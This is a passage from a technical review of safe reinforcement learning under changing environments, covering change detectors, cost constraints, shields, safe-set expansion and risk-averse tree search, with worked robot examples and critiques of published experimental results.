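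The same algorithm declared only 1.2 changes when each of the ten changes turned the worst option into the best by a small margin. These changes are hard to detect because they are small and because they happen to the option the agent has least reason to try. In the setting with larger changes, however, detectors that relied on the learner's ordinary choices had even lower regret than the one with forced trials. This is probably because the underlying learners were optimistic, and optimistic learners never entirely stop trying any option.

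Later work has strengthened the case against MASTER. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) calculate that, in problems with a finite table of states and actions, MASTER would need at least $1.4 \times 10^{19}$ episodes before it could detect any change. They also report an error in the proof of its regret bound, and they believe the error can't be fixed. The proof conditions on an event that changes the probabilities of some random choices, but then uses the original probabilities. The same group develops rival methods, beginning with *DAL* (2025), but the arithmetic behind the thresholds is easy to check.

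*DARLING* also presents a replacement that monitors the environment directly. For every combination of state, action and step, it keeps separate records of the rewards and the next states. On the ledge, it would track how often a step forward ends on the floor below. The method collected more reward than the methods it was compared with on ten test problems, each with 50,000 episodes and some with hundreds of changes.

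To fill its records, the agent periodically spends a whole episode choosing actions completely at random. The delay then depends on how often these episodes reach the place that changed. Let $\alpha$ be the share of random episodes, $A$ the number of actions and $p$ the chance that random actions lead to the state in question. Collecting $n$ observations of one action there takes roughly

$$\frac{A\,n}{p\,\alpha}$$

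episodes. With four actions, a 10% chance of reaching the state and one random episode in 20, 64 observations take about 51,000 episodes. The theory assumes that $p$ is above some minimum everywhere. A place that the agent can reach only by ten correct moves in a row has a $p$ of about one in a million, so the monitor would practically never see it change.

Random episodes are also as dangerous as epsilon-greedy exploration with $\varepsilon$ at 1. The test problems measured only reward and reset after every episode, so they give no evidence about an agent that can be destroyed.

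### Forecasting whether the agent can keep up

After an alarm signals that the agent's knowledge is outdated, the agent still needs time to learn what to do instead. Tomashevskiy proposes treating this adaptation time as a separate safety limit. A future situation counts as unsafe if the agent probably can't adapt to it quickly enough, even if a fully adapted agent would have no trouble there.

The method first estimates how much adaptation is coming. A neural network reads a window of recent transitions and summarises the current conditions as a list of numbers, $\hat\kappa_t$. A second network forecasts what this summary will be ten updates later. The distance between the two is the forecast shift:

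$$A_t = \lVert \hat\kappa_{t+10} - \hat\kappa_t \rVert$$

The next quantity is the agent's recovery capacity, $C$. During training, the method records each shift after which the agent kept its rate of safety violations below a chosen level over the following 1,000 steps. It then sets $C$ to a high quantile of the sizes of those shifts. The ratio $\rho_t = A_t / C$ compares the two. (The paper adds a tiny constant to $C$ to avoid dividing by zero.)

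When the ratio exceeds 1, the method lowers the risk it will accept:

$$\tau_t = \tau_0 - \lambda \max(0,\, \rho_t - 1)$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the normal risk limit and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the limit tightens. Suppose the capacity is 2, the forecast shift is 3, $\tau_0$ is 0.5 and $\lambda$ is 0.4. The ratio of shift to capacity is 1.5, so the limit drops to 0.3. A component called a shield then checks each proposed action and replaces any whose predicted risk is above 0.3 with the least risky permitted action. If no action passes, the agent takes a cautious fallback action. The method can also subtract a penalty for risky actions from the reward during learning, again only when the ratio exceeds 1.

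Tomashevskiy tested this on a simulated car merging onto a highway. The traffic switched between regimes that differed in density, speed, aggressiveness and the noise in the car's observations. Ten runs of 20,000 steps with different random seeds compared the ordinary learning algorithm DQN with versions that added the penalty, the shield or both. The table gives the percentage of steps with a violation, meaning a collision or a dangerously close approach, with 95% confidence intervals:

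| Version | First 1,000 steps after a switch | Steps 3,000 to 5,000 after a switch | Worst 1,000-step stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 6.9 ± 0.7 | 7.0 ± 0.5 | 8.4 ± 0.4 |
| Penalty only | 5.6 ± 2.2 | 6.0 ± 0.5 | 4.2 ± 2.7 |
| Shield only | 5.1 ± 1.2 | 3.1 ± 0.6 | 3.4 ± 1.7 |
| Both | 4.4 ± 1.0 | 4.0 ± 0.3 | 5.4 ± 1.0 |

The version with both additions had 36% fewer violations than ordinary DQN in the early period, and their confidence intervals don't overlap. It also had fewer violations than the shield alone in that period, but the difference is within the margins of error. The shield alone did best in the later period and the worst stretch.

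These numbers are weaker evidence about recovery than they appear. In the main test, the traffic had a 50% chance of switching at every step, so a window of 1,000 steps contained about 500 switches. The traffic was therefore switching constantly in both the "early" and "later" periods, which would explain why ordinary DQN scored almost the same in each. Tomashevskiy acknowledges that the windows don't isolate recovery from a single switch. The paper describes the benefit as mainly short-term, but its table shows a larger reduction in the later period (42%) than in the early one. Switches were rarer in further tests, but they still averaged one every 100 steps in the setting with the fewest.

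Some of the figures are also inconsistent with their definitions. For the penalty-only and shield-only versions, the violation rate reported for the worst 1,000-step stretch of a run is lower than the average over many such stretches from the same run, which is impossible. At least one column must come from a different calculation than the one the paper describes.

The experiment also doesn't compare the method with a shield that has a fixed limit, which is the most important comparison for testing the central idea. Almost any shield that blocks risky manoeuvres should reduce collisions, so the forecast and the capacity estimate may have contributed little. The paper doesn't report how well the cars merged either, so some of the added safety may come from driving too cautiously to be useful.

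The capacity estimate counts only the shifts from which the agent recovered, so failures don't lower it. If the agent recovered from one shift of size 3 but failed to recover from nine others of the same size, the one success can still raise the estimate. The estimate can also become outdated, since networks that keep learning may lose some of their ability to adapt.

The main limitation is that Tomashevskiy calibrates the capacity on shifts the agent has already met. A network trained on changes in traffic may produce nearly the same summary for an icy road as for ordinary traffic. The forecast shift is then small, and the limit does not change. The method also cannot forecast a sudden event like the spill, because nothing in the robot's earlier transitions indicates that it is coming. The summary starts to change only once the robot is on the wet floor, so the method has the same kind of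 delay as any other detector. Even when the limit tightens, how well it restrains the agent depends on the accuracy of the risk estimates, which may date from before the change.

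## Why safeguards built on the old model can fail too

A safeguard meant to catch a policy's mistakes has to predict which actions are dangerous, and it often does so with the same model as the policy, or from the same training data. A change in the environment can then make both wrong at once. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning Methods for Nonstationary Environments*, notes that most safe learning methods assume an unchanging environment, and that it isn't always clear how far their original limits hold during and after a shift.

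### Limits on expected cost

A common safeguard is a limit on how much harm the agent may do on average. The formal version is a constrained Markov decision process, which Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, define by adding a cost $C(s,a)$ and a limit $d$ to the ordinary decision problem. The agent looks for the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy

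$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{i=0}^{\infty}\gamma^i\, C(s_i,a_i)\right] \le d$$

If accidents are measured separately from reward, designers can state directly how many they will accept. Otherwise they have to pick a penalty, such as 100 points for a fall, and hope it produces the right amount of caution.

Suppose each fall counts as 1 unit toward the delivery robot's safety limit, with no discounting, and the limit is 0.05 per trip, so at most one trip in twenty may end in a fall. On the dry ledge, 4.9% of trips end in a fall, which is within the limit. After the spill, 41% do, about eight times the limit. A robot that uses its old model to check for violations still calculates 4.9% and finds none.

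Agents that keep learning can measure their costs instead of predicting them. The algorithm PPO-Lag, for example, subtracts a penalty from the reward for each unit of cost and raises that penalty while the measured cost is above the limit. This will eventually steer the robot to the detour, but the penalty rises only after the falls have happened.

The limit is also an average, so it doesn't rule out any particular accident. A policy that destroys the robot on one trip in a thousand easily satisfies a limit of 0.05, even though the robot makes no deliveries after that trip.

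### Shields and the errors they inherit

A shield, like the one in the merging-car experiment, evaluates a policy's proposed actions one at a time. In its simplest form, it uses a model to predict the probability that an action leads to harm. If that probability is at most $\delta$, the shield allows the action; otherwise, it substitutes another. The policy can be any program, even one that nobody has checked, because the shield evaluates only the proposed actions.

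How much protection is left when the model is wrong? Let $H$ be the set of harmful next states, $\hat p$ the model's probabilities for an action, and $p$ the true ones. Let $\epsilon$ be the summed absolute error, as in the simulation lemma. Both sets of probabilities add up to 1, so whatever the model takes from some states it must give to others. The underestimates therefore make up exactly half of the summed error. In the worst case, all of them fall on harmful states:

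$$p(H) - \hat p(H) \;\le \sum_{s':\,p>\hat p}\big(p(s')-\hat p(s')\big) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{s'}\big|p(s')-\hat p(s')\big| \le \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The shield guarantees only that $\hat p(H) \le \delta$, so the true risk of an action it lets through can be as high as

$$p(H) \le \delta + \frac{\epsilon}{2}$$

The ledge example reaches this worst case. The old model gives each step a 1% chance of a fall, so a shield with $\delta = 0.01$ lets the robot go ahead. The true chance is 10%. The summed error for the spill is 0.18, and adding half of it to $\delta$ gives a limit of $0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10$, which equals the true chance.

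A stricter threshold does not always solve the problem. With an error of this size, even a shield that allows only actions with a predicted risk of zero could allow one with a real risk of 9%. The bound also assumes that the shield has the right list of harmful states and the robot's correct position. A mirrored camera makes the shield check the action in the wrong place, so even an accurate model of the ledge does not help.

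A shield is most useful when its mistakes are unrelated to the policy's. Suppose the policy proposes a dangerous action one time in ten, and the shield misses one dangerous action in ten. If the mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous action gets through one time in a hundred. If both sets of mistakes come from the same outdated figure, the shield misses every dangerous action the policy proposes, and the rate stays at one in ten. A simple rule that halts the robot whenever its wheels slip is cruder than a shield with a full model, but it doesn't depend on the outdated 1% figure.

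Checking one action at a time can also fail when the environment hasn't changed, because small risks add up over many steps. A shield that accepts a 1% risk at each step puts no limit on the total. In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) study shields that block an action if its risk is more than a set multiple of the lowest achievable risk. They show that such shields don't guarantee any overall level of safety, even when the model is right.

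Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can keep the overall risk below a limit and still allow every policy that respects the limit. Suppose a lift takes a robot to one of two floors with equal probability. Each floor has a safe door and a fatal one, and the overall risk may be at most 50%. A policy that picks the fatal door on only one floor is within the limit, but a policy that picks it on both is certain to destroy the robot. When the robot heads for the fatal door upstairs, the shield has no information about what it would have done downstairs. To rule out certain destruction, the shield must block the fatal door on at least one floor, which also blocks the acceptable policy that picks the fatal door only there. Heck and colleagues therefore build shields that keep the guarantee and give up some acceptable policies, but the guarantee still holds only "within the assumed model".

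### Safe sets that grow step by step

Engineers can also start from a few settings they know to be safe and let the agent extend the range gradually. SafeOpt, an algorithm that Yanan Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, does this for problems such as tuning a controller. Let $f(x)$ measure how safe a setting $x$ is, and let $h$ be the lowest acceptable value. SafeOpt assumes that $f$ is smooth, in the sense that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. An untried setting $x'$ then counts as safe if some setting $x$ in the safe set satisfies

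$$f_{\text{low}}(x) - L\,|x - x'| \ge h$$

where $f_{\text{low}}(x)$ is a cautious estimate of $f(x)$ from the measurements so far.

Suppose the robot is searching for the highest speed at which it can safely take a corner. Here $f$ is its spare grip, $h$ is 0 and $L$ is 2 per metre per second. Its spare grip at 1 m/s is 0.4, so every speed up to 1.2 m/s is safe. It tries 1.2 m/s, measures a spare grip of 0.3, and can now go up to 1.35 m/s.

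Then the floor gets wet, which reduces the grip by 0.5 at every speed. At 1 m/s the robot is now 0.1 short, so it skids at the speed it started from. The smoothness assumption still holds, because neighbouring speeds differ in grip by no more than they did before. But the method also relies on an assumption missing from the formula, that a measurement from this morning is still valid this afternoon, and this no longer holds.

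Smoothness alone is hard to establish. SafeOpt makes its estimates with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts unmeasured values from nearby measured ones and gives each prediction a margin of error. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) object in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* that safety guarantees of this type rest on assumptions that are "nearly impossible to validate experimentally".

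### Damaged robots and a coffee mug

Coursey and colleagues used three simulated robots to test how well learned safe behaviour holds up after a change. The first is a two-legged runner, the "half-cheetah", which earns reward for speed but incurs a cost whenever it exceeds about 3.2 m/s. Every million steps, it loses its front or back leg or gets it back. The second, a four-legged "ant" with a limit of about 2.6 m/s, loses two legs at a time. The third, a robotic arm, has to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer, then repeat all three, with two million steps for each task. A coffee mug stands between the arm and its target, and the cost at each step is the mug's tilt in degrees.

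The speed limits and the rule about the mug stayed the same throughout, but Coursey and colleagues report that all the methods violated the constraints more at the start of a new task. These agents have no explicit model of their environment. They learned to stay within the limits with a particular body or task, and that learning is stored in the weights of their networks. Motor commands that keep a damaged runner below the speed limit may well push a repaired one above it.

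The effect is clearest with the arm. One method, constrained policy optimization (CPO), restricts each policy update to changes that should keep the expected cost within the limit. When the task switched from the tap to the button, CPO's costs rose sharply. They did so again when the button task returned, apparently because the agent had forgotten how to avoid the mug there.

A more cautious method, Safe EWC, was an exception and showed no such jump in the arm's tasks. It subtracts five times the cost from the reward and penalizes changes to the network weights that mattered most in earlier tasks, so that the agent forgets less. But it rarely completed the tasks, and an arm that seldom reaches the button has fewer chances to knock over the mug in front of it.

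| Method on the robotic arm | Success rate | Total cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, with no safeguard | 89% ± 17 | 112,210 ± 245,724 |
| CPO | 85% ± 24 | 68,818 ± 92,071 |
| PPO-Lag | 12% ± 22 | 55,758 ± 97,359 |
| CPPO-PID, a variant of PPO-Lag | 1% ± 2 | 18,057 ± 20,716 |
| Safe EWC | 14% ± 24 | 25,014 ± 23,110 |

The spreads are standard deviations over five runs and all three tasks together, and several are larger than the averages. A few bad runs or one difficult task could account for much of the difference in cost between CPO and Safe EWC. The difference in success is much clearer. Safe EWC also did worse on safety per completed task, with about twice CPO's cost.

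Caution hurt performance less on the walking robots. With the ant, Safe EWC had a cost of 312 ± 66 against 886 ± 86 for CPO, and their rewards were almost equal. With the half-cheetah, the costs were 393 ± 452 and 496 ± 110, too close to tell which method was safer. However, a low cost on these robots can also be a sign of failure, because a robot that walks slowly can't break the speed limit. One method that replayed old experience had a tenth of PPO's cost on the half-cheetah, but only a quarter of its reward.

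Coursey and colleagues also tried protecting old weights selectively, so that the agent could more easily forget habits that had led to violations. The ant's new habits were still unsafe, with a cost of 11,209, compared with 11,062 when the method protected weights without regard to cost.

The agents had an advantage in this test because they were told when each task began. An agent that had to detect the change itself would commit more violations before it did so. The limits were also soft, because the agents had to respect them only on average and a spilled mug didn't end the episode. A rise in violations just after a change would be far more serious if each one could destroy the robot. Coursey and colleagues leave the problem of hard limits open.

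### Shields for a change in what counts as safe

When the building's managers stored drums of solvent under the ledge, the robot's movements stayed the same but a fall from the ledge became more dangerous. A shield designed for the old safety rules would have to be recomputed, which can take too long while the agent is moving. In *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025) do most of this computation in advance.

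Corsi and colleagues use the example of a robot among obstacles that it sees only when it gets close. They divide the visible square around it into cells, any of which might contain an obstacle. With 400 cells there are $2^{400}$ possible arrangements, too many to prepare for one by one, so they compute one shield for each cell. At run time they take the shields for the occupied cells and keep only the actions that all of them allow. They then remove any action that could lead to a dead end, where no safe action is left.

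The robot also treats everything beyond its field of view as an obstacle. If the latest view leaves it with no safe action, it keeps using the previous shield, which is still valid because it never relied on unseen ground.

The shields were safe in all 70 simulated navigation problems. The simulator followed the same rules as the proof, so this result follows from the construction and is not independent evidence. The guarantee holds only if the obstacles stay where they are, the new safety rule is one of the prepared combinations, and the robot moves as the model assumes. The robot covers up to 0.04 units per step, and the model allows for disturbances of at most 0.01 units per step in each direction. A wet floor that made the robot slide another 0.02 units would invalidate the guarantee.

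The method also has practical drawbacks. Preparation took about 3 to 19 minutes, depending on the grid, and each update took from a fraction of a second to a few seconds. The simulated robot moves in steps of 0.1 seconds, so a real one would often have to wait for its shield. The simulated robot also sometimes got stuck.

### Shields with proved bounds on the unknowns

Feng and colleagues handle uncertainty about how the system itself behaves. An engineer writes a model with unknown quantities and proves, with a computer's help, that the shield is safe for all their values within certain bounds. As the agent operates, it narrows these bounds using noisy measurements, so the shield can permit more actions. Each update uses up part of the total probability of error that the designers will accept. The agent must also choose which measurements to combine before it sees their values, because otherwise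 it could keep only the favourable ones.

One example is a train whose brakes may be weaker than the driver's command implies. A train at speed $v$ that brakes at a rate $b$ needs a distance of $v^2/2b$ to stop. If it travels at 20 m/s and the shield initially relies on a braking rate of only 0.5 m/s², it must start braking 400 m before the signal. After enough measurements, the guaranteed rate rises to 0.8 m/s², and the train can start braking 250 m before it.

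This works as long as the brakes stay the same. Suppose rain lowers the true braking rate to 0.6. The train needs 333 m to stop but starts braking at 250 m, so it passes the signal at 10 m/s. The original, more pessimistic shield would have stopped it in time. The shield is now unsafe because of the same measurements that made it more useful. In this framework the bounds can only tighten, because the proof treats the unknowns as fixed. Designers can reset the bounds at the start of each episode, as Feng and colleagues do in most of their tests, but on a moving train a person or system must first detect the rain.

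The experiments covered trains, a robot that has to find a bridge at night, and an aircraft avoiding another aircraft. The table gives average crashes per run during training, over three runs, and the rewards the agents earned afterwards:

| Task | Crashes without a shield | Crashes with either shield | Reward, no shield | Reward, adaptive shield | Reward, fixed shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
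| Train on a hill | 111 | 0 | 8.3 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varied tracks, precise sensor or rough terrain | 103 | 0 | 10.0 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varied tracks, noisy sensor or smooth terrain | 94 | 0 | 9.5 | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge | 326 | 0 | 3.9 | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding another | 987 | 0 | 6.7 | 6.6 | 4.5 |

The fixed shield prevented crashes just as well as the adaptive one, so adaptation improved only performance. The robot at the river learned the task with the adaptive shield but failed completely with the fixed one. None of the tests included a change that violated the proof's assumptions.

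### Shields that infer the new dynamics

A shield can also re-estimate the dynamics continually, so that its bounds widen as well as narrow. Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts*, assume that the environment depends on hidden quantities such as friction and mass. They train a set of networks $g_1,\dots,g_k$ in advance, and predict the next state as a weighted sum of their outputs:

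$$\hat s_{t+1} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} b_i\, g_i(s_t,a_t)$$

The networks stay fixed during deployment. Only the weights $b_i$ change, and the agent can fit them to its recent transitions by ordinary least squares, which is much faster than retraining the networks.

Predictions are still uncertain, so the shield adds a margin using conformal prediction, which sets the margin from the size of past errors. With $t$ past errors and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the margin is the $\lceil (t+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$-th smallest error. For 99 errors and a miss rate of 2%, that is the 98th smallest. If the next error comes from the same conditions as the others, it will fall within this margin with a probability of at least 98%.

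After a change, the next error does not come from the same conditions as the old ones. Suppose the robot's past errors were all below 2 cm and every new one is about 10 cm. With a record of 99 old errors, the margin widens after two of the large ones, but with 9,999 it takes about 200. Kwon and colleagues therefore use an adaptive version that keeps adjusting the threshold to recent errors. It still can't adjust until some misses have occurred. A miss is a bad prediction, not necessarily an accident, so the robot can collect misses harmlessly if they happen away from the ledge.

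The shield scores each candidate action by taking its predicted distance from danger and subtracting the margin twice, once for errors about the robot and once for errors about its surroundings. (Safety measures other than distance in ordinary units need a scaling factor.) If the predicted distance is 30 cm and the margin is 5 cm, the score is 20 cm and the action passes. If the margin grows to 16 cm, the score is −2 cm and the shield rejects the action. When every candidate fails, the shield picks the one with the highest score, which can still be dangerous.

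Kwon and colleagues prove that the long-run share of steps with a violation stays at or below the permitted miss rate if the margin stays as accurate as promised and a safe action is available at every step. At their setting of 2%, that still allows 20 violations in 1,000 steps. If safe actions are sometimes missing, the bound rises, in the worst case to 100%.

They tested the method on two simulated robots, called Car and Point, in four tasks. During training, gravity, friction, mass and other quantities ranged from 0.3 to 1.7. In the final tests, the values were between 0.15 and 0.3 or between 1.7 and 2.5, and there were more obstacles. When used with a training penalty for risky actions, the shield achieved high reward and a low rate of violations in all four tasks. Two of the six standard methods in the comparison also kept violations low, but they got less reward. Each method had only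 three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence. The full check was necessary on 7% to 29% of steps, and it lengthened an episode by at most about 45%.

The test values lay outside the training range, so this is better evidence about change than a test under familiar conditions, but the quantities themselves had already varied in training. The fixed networks must be able to describe the new environment, and a mixture trained on different frictions may not be able to describe a broken wheel, for example. The shield also skips its full check when the robot seems far enough from any hazard, which is safe only if the robot can't move farther in one step than the designers assumed.

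The hidden quantities in these tests also changed only between episodes. A spill partway through a trip is harder to handle, because the shield's weights and margin are both still based on the dry floor when the robot reaches the ledge. Unless the corridor is wet too, the shield uses the old margin for the robot's first step on the ledge.

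## Planning for the worst until the new environment is known

A robot whose model may be wrong can plan for the most harmful conditions that are plausible, and act less cautiously as it learns. On a wet ledge, for example, it needs only a range that includes the true chance of falling, not the exact figure.

### The environment as an opponent

Lecarpentier and Rachelson's risk-averse tree search uses an idea from chess programs, which pick a move assuming the opponent will make the most damaging reply. The agent picks the action with the highest value, and an imaginary opponent picks the transition probabilities and rewards that minimize that value.

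The opponent's choices have limits. Lecarpentier and Rachelson assume that the agent knows the environment as it is now, and that the environment drifts no faster than a known rate $L_p$. They measure drift by the Wasserstein distance $W$, which multiplies the amount of probability that moves by how far it moves. At $k$ steps ahead, the probabilities can then be at most $kL_p$ away from the present ones, $p_0$. Let $p_{\text{worst}}$ put all the probability on the next state with the lowest value. The planner uses

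$$\hat p = (1-\lambda)\,p_0 + \lambda\,p_{\text{worst}}, \qquad \lambda = \min\left(1,\ \frac{k L_p}{W(p_{\text{worst}},\,p_0)}\right)$$

and lowers the expected rewards in a similar way.

Suppose the robot is at the start of the dry ledge, a fall counts as one unit of distance, $L_p$ is 0.02 per step, and the rewards can't change. The planner assigns fall risks of 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% and 9% to the five steps. The chance of getting across decreases to 77% and the ledge is worth about −15, so the robot takes the detour, which has no drop for the opponent to use. Even with $L_p$ at 0.001, the ledge would be worth only 3.6, and the robot would still choose the detour.

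This robot is safe from the spill only by luck, because it was already avoiding the ledge. A spill adds nine percentage points of risk at once, which violates the assumption of slow drift. While the ledge is dry, avoiding it loses the robot about 0.6 points per trip.

Lecarpentier and Rachelson tested the risk-averse planner on the bridge, a grid with holes along the way and a goal at each end, the right-hand one nearer. The grid isn't slippery at first, but one or both sides become slippery over time. A planner that used only a snapshot of the current grid always set off to the right, while the risk-averse planner always went left. Each planner did better than the other when only the side it avoided became slippery. In the worst 5% of episodes, the risk-averse planner had a better average than even a planner that knew exactly how the grid would change, because the informed planner maximizes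 the average over all episodes.

The method needs a lot of computation because it examines every branch. With four actions and three possible outcomes for each, a tree six steps deep has $12^6$ endpoints, or about three million.

### Cautious at first, bolder with data

Luo and colleagues object that an agent rarely knows its new environment, and that it shouldn't stay pessimistic about places it has already learned about. Their method, Adaptive Monte Carlo Tree Search, works as follows:

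1. A monitor tells the agent that the environment has changed, but not how.
2. The agent copies the weights of its old Bayesian neural network into a new one. It also draws new random values for a few extra inputs, called latent parameters, that represent whatever is peculiar to the new environment. It keeps the old network for comparison.
3. Before each action, the agent runs a tree search. Whenever the search has to simulate the result of an action, it calculates how much more uncertain the new network is than the old one. It does this separately for epistemic uncertainty about that state and action and for average aleatoric uncertainty.
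4. If the epistemic difference is at most 0.02 and the aleatoric difference is at most 0, the search draws the next state from the new network. Otherwise it uses the worst next state that the old network considers reachable.
5. The agent takes the action that the search favours and records the result.
6. After every fifth episode, the agent retrains if it has at least 50 new transitions, adjusting the latent parameters first and then the weights.

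Step 4 treats the worst reachable outcome as certain. This is more pessimistic than risk-averse tree search, which moves only part of the probability toward worse outcomes. In the robot's simulations, every cautious step on the ledge would end in a fall, whether the old estimate of the risk was 1% or 10%.

The aleatoric threshold of zero also has a large effect, because it keeps the search cautious everywhere for as long as the new environment seems more random than the old one. On ice that has become more slippery, the search should stay cautious permanently if the estimates are accurate. Learning should therefore help mainly when the environment has become more predictable. Luo and colleagues' test of the method's parts fits this. A version that was always cautious also beat ordinary search by a wide margin on very slippery ground, and fell behind the full method only as the slipping decreased.

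The search's early caution depends on the new latent parameters. If the new network were an exact copy of the old one, both differences would be zero and the search would rely on the copy from the first decision.

### Scores on the three grids

Luo and colleagues compared their planner with risk-averse tree search on grids that had originally had $p = 0.7$. They gave the risk-averse planner the true new model, the exact old model or an estimate of the old model. The scores are average discounted rewards:

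| Grid and new $p$ | Risk-averse, true model | Risk-averse, exact old model | Risk-averse, estimated old model | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cliff walking, 0.4 | 0.650 ± 0.04 | 0.079 ± 0.17 | 0.630 ± 0.04 | 0.778 ± 0.02 |
| Cliff walking, 0.5 | 0.605 ± 0.03 | 0.384 ± 0.15 | 0.664 ± 0.04 | 0.815 ± 0.02 |
| Cliff walking, 0.6 | 0.670 ± 0.04 | 0.253 ± 0.15 | 0.607 ± 0.04 | 0.830 ± 0.01 |
| Cliff walking, 0.8 | 0.647 ± 0.08 | 0.625 ± 0.08 | 0.680 ± 0.04 | 0.871 ± 0.01 |
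| Cliff walking, 0.9 | 0.614 ± 0.07 | 0.758 ± 0.02 | 0.622 ± 0.04 | 0.883 ± 0.01 |
| Cliff walking, 1.0 | 0.750 ± 0.04 | 0.000 ± 0.00 | 0.000 ± 0.00 | 0.694 ± 0.00 |
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | 0.401 ± 0.16 | 0.264 ± 0.19 | 0.225 ± 0.18 | 0.426 ± 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 0.5 | 0.422 ± 0.16 | 0.239 ± 0.18 | 0.336 ± 0.17 | 0.446 ± 0.13 |
| Frozen lake, 0.6 | 0.370 ± 0.15 | 0.528 ± 0.14 | 0.500 ± 0.13 | 0.474 ± 0.07 |
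| Frozen lake, 0.8 | 0.485 ± 0.09 | 0.514 ± 0.06 | 0.416 ± 0.09 | 0.516 ± 0.11 |
| Frozen lake, 0.9 | 0.146 ± 0.07 | 0.169 ± 0.05 | 0.169 ± 0.05 | 0.490 ± 0.12 |
| Frozen lake, 1.0 | 0.889 ± 0.02 | 0.000 ± 0.00 | 0.000 ± 0.00 | 0.782 ± 0.02 |

The adaptive planner's best results are in cliff walking. At $p = 0.4$ it scores 0.778, compared with −0.518 for ordinary search with the old model. For $p$ from 0.4 to 0.9, it beats every version of the risk-averse planner by more than the margins of error. On the frozen lake, its scores for $p$ from 0.4 to 0.8 are within the margins of error of the risk-averse planner's scores.

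The adaptive planner surprisingly beat a risk-averse planner that already knew the new environment, probably because the risk-averse planner looked only three steps ahead, as deeper trees took hours per decision. The adaptive planner ran 30,000 simulations in 4 to 7 seconds, while the risk-averse planner took 20 to 25 seconds. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the benefit of adapting. Luo and colleagues say that the adaptive planner lost to the fully informed one only once, but their table has two such cases, both at $p = 1.0$.

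The two old models also gave oddly different results in cliff walking at 0.4, where the risk-averse planner scored 0.079 with the exact model and 0.630 with an estimate of it. If a small estimation error can change the score that much, other gaps in the table may also be partly accidental.

The drawback of caution is clearest at $p = 1.0$, where the agent no longer slips. In cliff walking, the risk-averse planner scores 0 with the old model, while the adaptive planner scores 0.694 and ordinary search with the old model scores 0.947. The risk-averse planner probably scores 0 because the safest way past a hole on slippery ice is to steer away from it and let a sideways slip carry the agent along. Once the ice is no longer slippery, an agent that does this pushes against the wall forever. The frozen lake scores fit this explanation, since the risk-averse planner with the exact old model drops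 from 0.514 at $p = 0.8$ to 0.169 at 0.9 and then to 0.

On the bridge, where no route is safe, caution helped little. At $p = 0.4$, the adaptive planner scored −0.642 ± 0.03, the risk-averse planner with the old model −0.684 ± 0.03, and ordinary search with the old model −0.707 ± 0.03. At $p = 1.0$, caution clearly lowered scores. Ordinary search scored 0.729, the adaptive planner 0.183, and the risk-averse planner 0.

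### A second benchmark, with a different winner

Keplinger and colleagues, whose team includes Luo, later ran the same two cautious planners on their own versions of the grids. They also tested AlphaZero, which guides a tree search with a trained neural network and takes no special precautions. None of the planners in this table had the new model:

| Grid and new $p$ | Adaptive | Risk-averse | AlphaZero |
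|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake, 0.4 | 0.67 ± 0.05 | 0.60 ± 0.05 | 0.06 ± 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 0.6 | 0.56 ± 0.05 | 0.88 ± 0.03 | 0.25 ± 0.04 |
| Frozen lake, 0.8 | 0.49 ± 0.05 | 0.97 ± 0.02 | 0.39 ± 0.05 |
| Cliff walking, 0.4 | −1,503 ± 54 | −778 ± 31 | −544 ± 46 |
| Cliff walking, 0.6 | −1,020 ± 36 | −315 ± 13 | 7 ± 8 |
| Cliff walking, 0.8 | −524 ± 24 | −232 ± 4 | 64 ± 3 |

The older risk-averse planner beats the adaptive one in five of the six rows, and in cliff walking AlphaZero beats both. One reason may be that the adaptive planner had less computing time than in the earlier study. It ran 100 simulations per decision on the lake and 3,000 on the cliff, compared with 30,000 in the earlier study, while the risk-averse planner searched to the same depth as before.

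On the lake, the risk-averse planner did equally well with the true new model, scoring 0.61, 0.86 and 0.97. This is the best evidence that caution can make up for an outdated model, but it didn't on the bridge at $p = 0.4$. There, the same planner scored −0.98 ± 0.02 with the old model, which means it fell into a hole almost every time, and 0.34 ± 0.09 with the new one.

### What the adaptive planner takes for granted

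The adaptive planner becomes cautious only after the monitor raises an alarm. If the monitor needs 18 steps on the wet floor to detect the spill, the robot takes those steps using its old model and ordinary search.

The planner's worst case also comes from the old model. If the robot learned on ice that was already somewhat slippery, its old model includes sideways slips, so the planner can prepare for more of them. But if it learned in a building where nothing ever slipped, each action has only one outcome in the old model. The planner then has no worse outcome to consider, and the robot would still walk along the edge. It also could not prepare for an open lift shaft where its old model has solid floor.

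This may have contributed to the poor results in Keplinger and colleagues' cliff grid, which starts with no slipping. At $p = 0.4$, the adaptive planner scored −1,503, barely better than ordinary search at −1,594. The effect can't be general, because on a frozen lake that also started with no slipping and became slippery over three steps, the adaptive planner reached the goal in 59% of episodes and ordinary search in 24%.

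Luo and colleagues set both thresholds by hand and used the same values on all three grids. A higher threshold makes the agent bolder sooner, and the method includes no way to determine how high is safe. An epistemic difference of 0.02 is expressed in squared units of whatever the network predicts, so a robot that measures position in centimetres would need a different value from one that uses metres.

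The grids are also small, and an agent that falls loses only part of one episode's reward. Retraining needs 50 recorded steps, ten times the length of the robot's ledge. Luo and colleagues report average rewards, so their results don't show how the agent behaved in those first steps. Run and Ding recommend reporting the accuracy of a planner's predictions separately from its performance, and measuring both before a change, just after it and after recovery. If the predictions are right and the agent still does badly, its planning is probably at fault. If it keeps predicting the old outcomes, it hasn't adapted.

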